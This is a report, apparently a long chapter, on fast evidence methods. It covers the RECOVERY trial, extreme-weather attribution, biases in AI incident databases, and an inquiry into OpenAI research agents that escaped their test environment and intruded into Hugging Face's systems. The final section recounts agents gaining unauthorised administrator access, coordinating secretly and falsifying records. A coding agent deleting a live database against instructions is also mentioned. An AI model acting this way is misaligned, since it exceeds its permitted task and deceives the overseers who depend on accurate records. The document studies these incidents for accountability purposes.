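The investigators first announced the dexamethasone result in a press release, which reached doctors quickly but left them waiting several days for a paper with the details. RECOVERY's monitoring committee faced the same lack of detail that November, when REMAP-CAP announced a 99.75% probability that the arthritis drug tocilizumab was better than no drug of its kind. The announcement was based on the first 303 patients assigned to such treatments or to none, and it did not give the type or size of the benefit. RECOVERY had already enrolled 1,858 patients in its own tocilizumab comparison, and the committee recommended that it continue.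 The final results, from 4,116 patients, confirmed that tocilizumab reduced deaths and showed that it also helped patients who were taking dexamethasone.

Doctors need guidelines that can quickly incorporate such results. A conventional guideline may go years between revisions, but the panel responsible for a living guideline revises it whenever important evidence appears. In September 2020, the World Health Organization issued living guidance recommending steroids for patients with severe or critical COVID-19, largely because of RECOVERY. European regulators also relied on the trial when they issued a positive opinion on dexamethasone, according to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*.

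Guidelines of this kind draw on living systematic reviews, which are updated as new trials appear. One such review, *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, was more cautious than the guideline panels. It rated RECOVERY at high risk of bias and the evidence on deaths as low-certainty. A panel could accept that rating and still recommend dexamethasone, because the drug was cheap and familiar and the patients who could benefit were at high risk of dying.

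### A protocol for extreme weather

Climate scientists cannot run a randomised trial of greenhouse gases because they have only one planet, so they simulate the comparison group. World Weather Attribution, an international group of researchers, does this soon after extreme weather to estimate whether climate change made it more likely or more severe. The group developed its method over four years and about two dozen studies before *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) set it out in eight steps. Three anonymous referees reviewed the paper.

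The team first decides whether to study an event. It is supposed to choose events by the severity of their impact, such as the number of people killed or affected, and never by the answer it expects. It also takes requests from weather services and aid organisations. Before going ahead, the team checks that it has enough past measurements, suitable models, a reviewed method for that type of weather, and local experts to consult.

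The second step is to define the event as one number for a fixed area, period and season, such as the highest three-day average rainfall over the Seine basin between April and June. An event looks rarer if researchers draw the boundary tightly around its worst part, so they try to match the definition to the harm. For heatwaves, they might use the afternoon temperature in India, where heat mainly affects people working outdoors, and a three-day average temperature in Europe, where the victims are often elderly people indoors.

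The team then looks for a trend in past measurements. It fits a statistical curve to the extremes, usually the highest value from each year, and lets the curve shift as the planet warms. The curve gives the chance of such an event today and around 1900. The team normally leaves out the event that prompted the study, because including a record-breaking value would exaggerate the trend.

The team cannot tell from measurements alone why extremes have changed. In India, for example, air pollution and irrigation have hidden much of the warming in the hottest afternoons. The team's fourth step is therefore to test climate models against the measurements and discard those that get the seasons, the geography or the variability of extremes wrong. If fewer than two models pass, the team does not make a firm statement. This happened with part of a 2017 heatwave, because the available models exaggerated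 how much extreme heat varies across the Balkans.

The fifth step is to use the remaining models to compare today's climate with one without human emissions. The team then averages the results from the models and the measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the models differ by more than chance can explain, the team widens the range of uncertainty. If they contradict the measurements, it reports that it has no answer. The 2020 protocol described this way of combining results as provisional. *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) later set out a formal method.

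In the last two steps, the team examines who was exposed to the weather and how vulnerable they were, then publishes. These factors sometimes matter more than climate change. When São Paulo ran short of water in 2014 and 2015, researchers found no trend towards lower rainfall, but far more people were using the supply and each was using more. Philip and her co-authors recommend preparing templates for four outcomes: climate change made the event more likely, made it less likely, had no effect on its likelihood, or had an effect that nobody can yet determine.

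### The probability ratio

The main result is usually a probability ratio:

PR = *p*₁/*p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the yearly chance of an event at least this extreme in today's climate, and *p*₀ is the chance in a climate without human-caused warming. In January 2026, the group studied a three-day heatwave in south-eastern Australia. Such heat now occurs about once every 5 years, compared with once every 25 without the warming, according to 21st Century Weather, an Australian research centre. So *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₀ is 0.04 and the ratio is 5. Over a century, Australians could expect about 20 such heatwaves in today's climate and 4 without the warming. The share of the risk due to the warming is 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, or 80%, but nobody can tell which 16 of the 20 heatwaves were the extra ones.

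The ratio can be misleading for very rare events. Suppose a city's yearly maximum temperatures follow a bell curve, and warming moves the curve up by one standard deviation. The yearly chance of reaching a temperature two standard deviations above the old average rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, a ratio of 7. At four standard deviations, the ratio is 43, although the city has warmed by the same amount. Curves fitted to real heat extremes often have an upper limit. If the old limit was below the new record, *p*₀ is zero and the ratio is infinite. So the group also reports how many degrees climate change added.

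### The Pacific Northwest in 2021

In late June 2021, extreme heat struck the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada. The Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6°C on 29 June, a national record. World Weather Attribution released its analysis on 7 July, and McSweeney (2021) reported it the same day in *Pacific north-west heatwave shows climate is heading into ‘uncharted territory’*. A journal published the peer-reviewed version 17 months later.

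The two columns below compare World Weather Attribution's *Western North American extreme heat virtually impossible without human-caused climate change* (2021) with *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022).

| | Rapid study, July 2021 | Journal version, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency today | About once in 1,000 years | About once in 1,000 years (at least 100) |
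| Without climate change | At least 150 times rarer | At least 150 times rarer |
| Heat added by climate change | About 2°C | About 2.0°C (1.2–2.8°C) |
| Frequency if global warming reaches 2°C | Every 5 to 10 years | Every 5 to 10 years |

The rapid study used forecasts for some temperatures, and replacing them with final data made little difference. Philip and colleagues submitted the paper in November 2021, and the editor asked for major revisions the following April, after two referees had commented. The headline numbers held up after the revisions. That is reassuring about the team's speed, but it is weaker evidence that the numbers are right, because largely the same people used the same method both times.

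In the journal version, the researchers acknowledge the main weakness. Averaged over the study area, the hottest day reached 39.7°C, and the previous record was 34.0°C. When they followed their usual practice and left out 2021, the fitted curve had an upper limit of about 35.5°C, which implied that the heatwave was impossible even in today's climate. They then required the curve to allow for the event and got a frequency of less than once in 10,000 years. Including 2021 in the data gave about once in 1,000 years. They found none of the three approaches fully satisfying and chose the last.

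With that choice, the measurements gave a probability ratio of 390, but with a 95% range from 3.2 to infinity. The team combined this with results from 21 climate models and reported only a lower bound, 150. These figures all depend on the assumption that the heatwave was an extremely rare chance event in a steadily warming climate. If warming had triggered some new process, such as a feedback between dry soil and hot air, similar heat could be much more common than once in 1,000 years. Both versions state this assumption, and the rapid study notes that the models show no sign of such a process.

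Bad luck on this scale is more plausible than it sounds. The heat covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so it could have struck any of some 60 areas of that size. If each area has a one-in-1,000 chance of such heat every year, it should occur somewhere on land about every 15 years.

### A study released during the heat

The group has since become faster. It published its analysis of a heatwave in western Europe on 26 June 2026, two days before temperatures fell below the red-alert level, according to ClimaMeter (2026), another rapid attribution project. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) reports that such heat in June would have been virtually impossible in 1976, and that in 2003 the daytime temperatures would have been about 10 times less likely than today and the night-time temperatures more than 100 times less likely.

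These comparisons are with recent decades, so the factor of 10 is not comparable with the factor of 150 for the Pacific Northwest. News reports can omit such details. St. John (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the heat was 200 times more likely than 20 years earlier, without separating days from nights in that sentence. A reader could easily have applied that figure to afternoon temperatures, for which the group estimated a factor of about 10. Philip's team had warned of a related problem in 2020, that most popular accounts of its results dropped the words "at least".

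### Objections to rapid attribution

Critics of event attribution object to how researchers choose events. Studies are more common in rich countries, and several important types of extreme weather have received little attention, according to *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*. Down To Earth's *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025* (2025) reported that World Weather Attribution studied 22 events in depth that year and found that climate change had made 17 of them more severe or more likely. The 22 events were not a random sample, so this result cannot be generalized to all extreme weather.

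Philip and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They note that even a neutral rule produces a skewed collection, because weather that has become rarer seldom occurs and so is seldom studied. To reduce this bias, they use thresholds for damage, including losses as a share of a country's population or economy, so that small and poor countries also qualify. They also publicise results that don't show an event became more likely. A cold wave in Peru in 2013 had become less likely, with a ratio of 0.08. For a drought in Ethiopia in 2015, the ratio was between 0.3 and 5, so climate change might have made it rarer or more common. These rules reduce the bias in each decision to start a study, but the totals still depend on which events the group chose to examine.

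A second objection concerns the models. *Towards reliable extreme weather and climate event attribution* (Bellprat, Guemas and colleagues, 2019) proposed correcting unreliable models by adjusting their trends and variability to match the measurements. Philip's team replied that this would defeat the purpose of using models, which is to check independently whether emissions explain the measured trend. The team preferred to reject models that failed its tests and investigate why. The reply is persuasive about trends, but the tests are weak when records are short, because a poor model can match the measurements by chance.

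The group also releases its studies before peer review, when journalists are most interested and outside specialists have had no chance to object. It responds that referees have already examined the method. A journal may not want a routine application of it, and the protocol calls for a reviewed paper when a team departs from established methods. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* adds that rapid studies have to stick to types of events the group has experience with. Several European weather services have also tested the published procedures in a pilot project, according to *How to Provide Useful Attribution Statements*.

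### Reviewing the method first

RECOVERY and World Weather Attribution both had their methods reviewed before they had results, so only applying the methods had to be fast. Reviewers could judge a method's soundness without knowing whose position the results would support, and the same could be true of a protocol for AI incidents. RECOVERY enrolled its first patient six days after submitting its protocol, whereas the World Weather Attribution protocol took 16 months from submission to publication. RECOVERY moved quickly partly because doctors already understood large, simple randomised trials.

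Review in advance protected RECOVERY more than it protects rapid weather attribution. Once the trial was running, random assignment determined who received each drug, and the outcome was death, which anyone could count. A weather team has to choose a new area, period and set of models for each event, so a referee who approved the general method in 2020 could not have checked those choices for a heatwave in 2021.

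Both teams also faced a problem they had not planned for. In RECOVERY, patients' ages differed between treatment groups, and the Pacific Northwest heat exceeded the upper limit of the fitted curve. Each team changed its analysis and disclosed the change, so readers could see how much the results depended on it.

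## AI incident databases: what their counts can show

RECOVERY's investigators knew how many patients received each drug and how many of them died, but the people who compile AI incident databases seldom know how often anyone used a system or how many of its failures never became public. They work mainly from news reports, so their totals depend on which incidents journalists noticed and which of those an editor or a computer program accepted. Readers still often treat the totals as a measure of danger. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that, according to the AI Incident Database, reports of AI incidents had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total.

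### How an event becomes a record

Editors at the AI Incident Database start with a source, usually a news story, and enter it as a "report". They then search the existing incidents for the same event. If they find it, they attach the report to that incident. Otherwise they create a new incident with its own number, as Atherton and McGregor explain in their guide. A later lawsuit over the same event counts as another report, so it does not raise the number of incidents. But editors may record a whole campaign as one incident and events within it as separate incidents, so the same harm can count twice.

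The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues described it in 2024. It held 1,597 on 27 July 2026, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). Some of the growth may come from changes in what editors accept. The criteria are, in the database's own words, a "growing rule set", because experts still disagree about what counts as AI.

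The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. The system adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Coverage of a lawsuit six months after an accident could therefore raise the OECD's total but not the AI Incident Database's.

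By November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, almost twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had in July. Some of the difference arises because the monitor defines hazards broadly. In one week of November, its models counted Norway's limits on new data centres as a hazard because the centres might cause power shortages. They also counted a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years.

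The AIAAIC repository covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agent Incident Registry* that people select and sort its entries by hand from public sources. Their own registry covers only AI agents and similar autonomous systems. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels and a second checked them all, but the second could see the first person's answers, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently.

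Only 184 of the registry's 487 records involve actual harm, and 199 describe weaknesses that someone found and disclosed, usually before anyone was hurt. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to reclassify incidents from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. A trend that appears in both is therefore only one piece of evidence.

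| Database | Sources | What qualifies | Who classifies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news reports | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Human editors | 1,597 (July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | Language models | About 18,935 (November 2026) |
| AIAAIC repository | Public sources | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Human editors | – |
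| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AI Incident Database | Whatever that database contains | Language models | No records of its own |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | Failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses of AI agents | Human reviewers | 487 (September 2026) |

### Ten incidents and eight models

Language models can sort thousands of incidents cheaply, but their labels are useful only if they are about as reliable as a person's. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and separately classified each incident by severity, cause, type and subtype of risk, and risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then settled their differences. Eight language models did the same task.

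The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the EU risk level was higher, at 0.56, but four of the eight models scored below zero on that classification. The team asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the errors and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the human score on all five classifications.

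This result probably overstates the model's performance, because the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. With so few incidents, one changed answer can also move a score by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside for testing.

The human score was also easy to beat, because the team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' final agreed answers. Suppose those final answers are correct, and that each reviewer and the model independently get 80% of incidents right. The model would match the final answers 80% of the time, but the reviewers might match each other only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the model would seem better than a person even though they were equally accurate.

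### Old events in new totals

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives the dates of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 78 of them happened before May, including a deepfake scam dated January 2020. Several events involving AI agents in late July missed the cutoff. A chart of incidents by date of entry would therefore reflect the editors' work as much as the failures of AI.

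An editor's interests can strongly affect a count. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led one editor, Atherton, to read the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. Of the 25 new incidents in the roundup's political influence category, 14 concern Kosovo, so this search more than doubled the category from 11. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groupings as a measure of how often harms occur.

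Editors also change the figures for past years as they work through the backlog. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that its numbers may differ from the database's latest ones for this reason. Reporting delay makes recent growth look too slow, while a larger editorial effort makes it look too fast. Readers cannot tell from the raw totals which effect is stronger.

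The OECD tries to correct for rising interest in AI by dividing its count of incidents and hazards by the total number of AI news events. Its website says that incidents seem to get more attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. This share is a better comparison than the raw count, but it also depends on how much other AI news appears. If newspapers print more stories about AI companies' stock prices, the share falls even if AI hurts as many people as before.

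### Six phases borrowed from epidemics

Health agencies faced similar problems with COVID-19 case counts and still had to advise governments. They often described the epidemic in phases, such as acceleration, peak and decline, because identifying a phase requires less precision than estimating an exact infection rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing each type of AI harm in phases too.

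| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use of the system |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
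| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and minor, because safeguards work |

A regulator might monitor a harm during its first two phases and send investigators during the next two. A harm can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

To find the phase, the researchers take incidents from the AI Incident Database and use nowcasting to correct for late reports. Where they can, they also divide the counts by a measure of exposure and use Google searches to adjust for public attention. They then apply fixed rules based on the level of incidents and whether it is rising.

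### A test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a method. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, as well as their total annual mileage. Abraham's team compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by two months, to allow for slow news coverage, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

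The researchers then assigned a phase to each month twice, once from the database and once from the collision reports. The phases agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, or 13 months. Some agreement would happen by luck. To calculate how much, they multiplied the share of months that each series put in a given phase, and added the results for all six phases. This gave 9.7%, or about eight months. A measure called Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

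κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from the database about the phase given in the official reports.

However, the method limited how well the database could agree with the official series. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence". The official series never received that label, because companies reported at least one collision every month. The two series therefore could not match in those 46 months, and even if they had matched in all the other 39, kappa would have reached only about 0.40. Counting only those 39 months, and assuming they had a similar mix of official phases, gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is still poor.

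The two series also cover different places, because the database includes incidents outside California. The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months rather than 85, so the dates, the month count, or both must be wrong.

These flaws make the exact kappa unreliable, but the database clearly missed important changes. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its service. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and the number fell to almost none. But the average level of self-driving incidents in the database rose slightly over the next six months, which the researchers attribute to a burst of media coverage. A regulator who relied on the database could have thought the suspension had made things worse.

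### Why miles driven matter

A raw count of incidents can hide an improvement in safety when a fleet grows, just as a raw count of deaths does when air travel grows. If a company's cars drive five times as many miles and still have two incidents a month, the rate per mile has fallen by 80%.

Abraham's team had mileage data for December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The database lists 39 incidents for the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was nearly flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. The researchers conclude that larger fleets, not more dangerous cars, explain the number of incidents.

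That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time. The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. The mileage data therefore remove a reason to think the cars were getting worse, but they don't show that the cars were getting better.

Abraham and colleagues want panels of experts to declare the phase, using the database and whatever else the experts know about the technology. They do not think better software would solve the problem. To demonstrate their approach, Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving records themselves and picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. The last two dates roughly mark the start and end of the period they consider riskiest.

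This was a weak test because the readers had also analysed the official reports they were trying to match. They acknowledge that their dates show when more or fewer cars were on the road, not when each car became safer or more dangerous. A fairer test would give the records to experts who had never seen the collision data.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham's team needed a substitute for miles driven. The researchers chose eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub and counted their stars, which users click to bookmark or endorse a project. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use.

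One analysis adjusted the count of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 for stars and Google searches. The adjusted risk appeared low until March 2022 and higher for the next 43 months, while the raw count did not surge until 2023. The shift from low to high still appeared after several changes to the model's settings, but its date was less stable, and one version of the analysis put it in September 2021.

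GitHub stars are a poor measure of use. Someone may star a program and never run it, and one scammer can make thousands of videos without starring anything. Commercial deepfake apps may not be on GitHub at all. The researchers accept that their phases describe reports relative to available tools and do not measure risk per use.

The results for 2025 show how much depends on this choice. From February to September, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the whole period. But the star index, used as the denominator, had also grown, so a more detailed version of the model labelled these months "rare mitigated". The researchers leave open whether the danger had eased or the index had only grown faster than the incidents. A regulator who relied on the label could have become less vigilant while reports were at their peak.

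### A blog post becomes a study

In early 2026, Atherton wrote on the AI Incident Database's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The Guardian's source was an informal roundup of recent incidents.

Abraham and colleagues tell this story to warn that the public wants clear statements about AI risks and may treat a casual one as research. Sean McGregor, who founded the database and co-wrote the paper, mentions the same article more proudly, listing it among the project's achievements in a post on the database's blog, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). The collected cases do show that criminals use deepfakes in many countries. But the phrase "study finds" suggests that someone had measured the scale of the fraud, which cannot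 be measured from a collection of news stories.

### Why companies and governments hold back

The companies that run AI systems would be the best source of better data, because they have the logs and know how many people use their products. When McGregor began work on the database in 2018, the plan was for companies and governments to contribute their own records. Eight years later, they largely have not done so.

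McGregor says liability discourages companies from writing incident reports. People who sue a company for damages must show that it harmed them, and an incident report describes harm. If a company writes an honest account of what went wrong, a court may order it to give that account to the people suing. The risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them incidents.

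Governments have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept this because it helps them defend themselves. McGregor expects much more resistance to a public list of AI harms because it could help people sue powerful companies. New laws require only the most serious cases to be reported to the authorities. In the United States, several research organisations were still calling for a national database at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

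McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, where they have experience and more support. He suggests that companies ask their lawyers to turn internal incidents into engineering requirements without creating new liabilities. This could make a company's own products safer, but other companies would not learn from its mistakes and outsiders could not check its account. Confidential sharing partly solves this problem. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site run by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, where companies can privately report attacks on or with AI. The public still cannot use such reports to calculate an incident rate.

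### What investors learn

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to publish regular reports for investors, so Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether AI incidents appear in those reports. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 companies, and searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the 12 months after each incident. They had fixed the main categories and calculations in advance and stored a digital fingerprint of the plan, which would reveal any later change to it.

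| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language covered both the same kind of technology and the same kind of harm as the incident in only 84 of the 278 cases. Companies tended to be specific when an incident had affected their accounts or led to formal legal action. For example, Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise.

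Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents, but leaving them out hardly changes the result. Chincholikar and Chawla checked their searches by reading every relevant filing for 40 incidents in the last two categories, and found no overlooked disclosures. The sample is too small to rule out an error rate as high as 7%. At that rate, about 20 more incidents would belong in the first two rows, but disclosure would still be rare.

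Meanwhile, the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covered more than 7,000 companies. Investors can therefore read a lot about possible problems with AI but almost nothing about actual incidents.

These findings fit McGregor's explanation, but they do not test it. Under US law, companies must generally disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. One harmful chatbot conversation may have very little effect on Alphabet's value, even if it matters enormously to a family. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a company that leaves an incident out of these filings has not necessarily broken the law. Their sample excludes private companies, to which they traced another 243 incidents.

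### Uses that do not need a rate

A single well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to make any changes. Without knowing how often such deletions happen, an engineer can still decide that an agent should not have permission to delete a live database.

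A large collection can also expose gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. A developer who used only InjecAgent would not have tested for any of these failures. The comparison works without a denominator because it depends only on whether a type of failure has occurred.

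News-based records are also good evidence of what the press covers. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks which are getting more or less attention. A government could use this to find harms that the press has begun to neglect, as long as it didn't assume that a theme with falling coverage was causing less harm.

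Editors also preserve records of events that would otherwise be hard to find. The Kosovo search distorted the count for the summer of 2026, but it made a group of local reports available to foreign researchers. Because the database is public and independent of the companies it covers, Chincholikar and Chawla could use it to check what those companies told their investors.

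## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers examined some of the agents' logs under terms agreed with OpenAI. Their report was one of six public accounts published within six weeks. Later accounts corrected earlier ones, but none of the six described a separate episode, which other outsiders made public nine days after the last account appeared.

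### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It attributed the intrusion to AI agents, but the company did not know which model had driven them or who was running it. Its staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. The commercial models they tried first had refused because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff instead ran a model that anyone can download on their own computers, and the company advised others to have one ready before an incident.

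OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible. On 17 July, its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. According to OpenAI's later technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had collected these records separately, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating the same event.

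OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July. The statement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July. But by then Hugging Face had shut the agents out almost a week earlier, and the August report lists several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed forbidden internet access.
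- On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the same hacking test, called ExploitGym, and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

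Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July outsiders were pressing OpenAI for details, and the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July OpenAI corrected its first statement, which had called the main model "pre-release". The model was an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release. In the same week Hugging Face published a technical account that was 23 pages long when printed (Fortune, 2026). On 5 August, OpenAI staff described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. The last two reports appeared on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from the outside investigators.

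| Date | Account | What it added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | The attackers were AI agents | Which model, and who was running it |
| 21 July | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI's responsibility and a first explanation of the motive | The earlier warnings and the number of agents |
| Late July | Hugging Face's technical account | Code and evidence from its own systems | Most of OpenAI's side |
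| 5 August | OpenAI's conference talk | Examples of the agents' messages, and activity since May | A full written account |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | Events from May to July, and the company's response | The agents' instructions, and code |
| 26 August | The outside investigators' report | How the agents reasoned and cooperated | Safeguards, training and nearly everything outside one week |

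In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's 37-page report was less technical than Hugging Face's shorter one. OpenAI's report left out the prompt that researchers had given the agents and the messages that OpenAI staff had shown at the conference. However, the company quoted several messages in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outside investigators summarised the instructions, which limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target. This helped establish that the agents had exceeded their task.

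### The terms of the inquiry

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their work.

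On 29 July, the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the records came from the final week. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the company's own investigation was adequate.

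The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. They stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they marked in the text. Readers therefore know where the important gaps are but cannot judge what was removed. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

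Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this concern had affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stood by their conclusions. Readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without it.

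### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It first provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. Its staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much they were missing.

On a second visit, in early August, the investigators took 100 random messages from a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those came from agents that the investigators could find in their transcripts. With so few messages, the true share of such messages could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to see a larger set.

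For the investigators' third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI staff searched for every agent that had used the message board during the incident, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. After this visit, the investigators had spent six days on site. They drew another 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them, which suggests that the transcripts covered about 86% to 97% of the board's activity. For six of the other seven messages, they found the agent but not the action. Editors of news-based databases have no comparable way to estimate what they have missed.

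The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the records. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their report would have treated those records as genuine.

### Analysis by a model from the incident

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, for most of the analysis. Its safety filters interfered with the work, as other models' filters had for Hugging Face, until OpenAI provided access without the filters.

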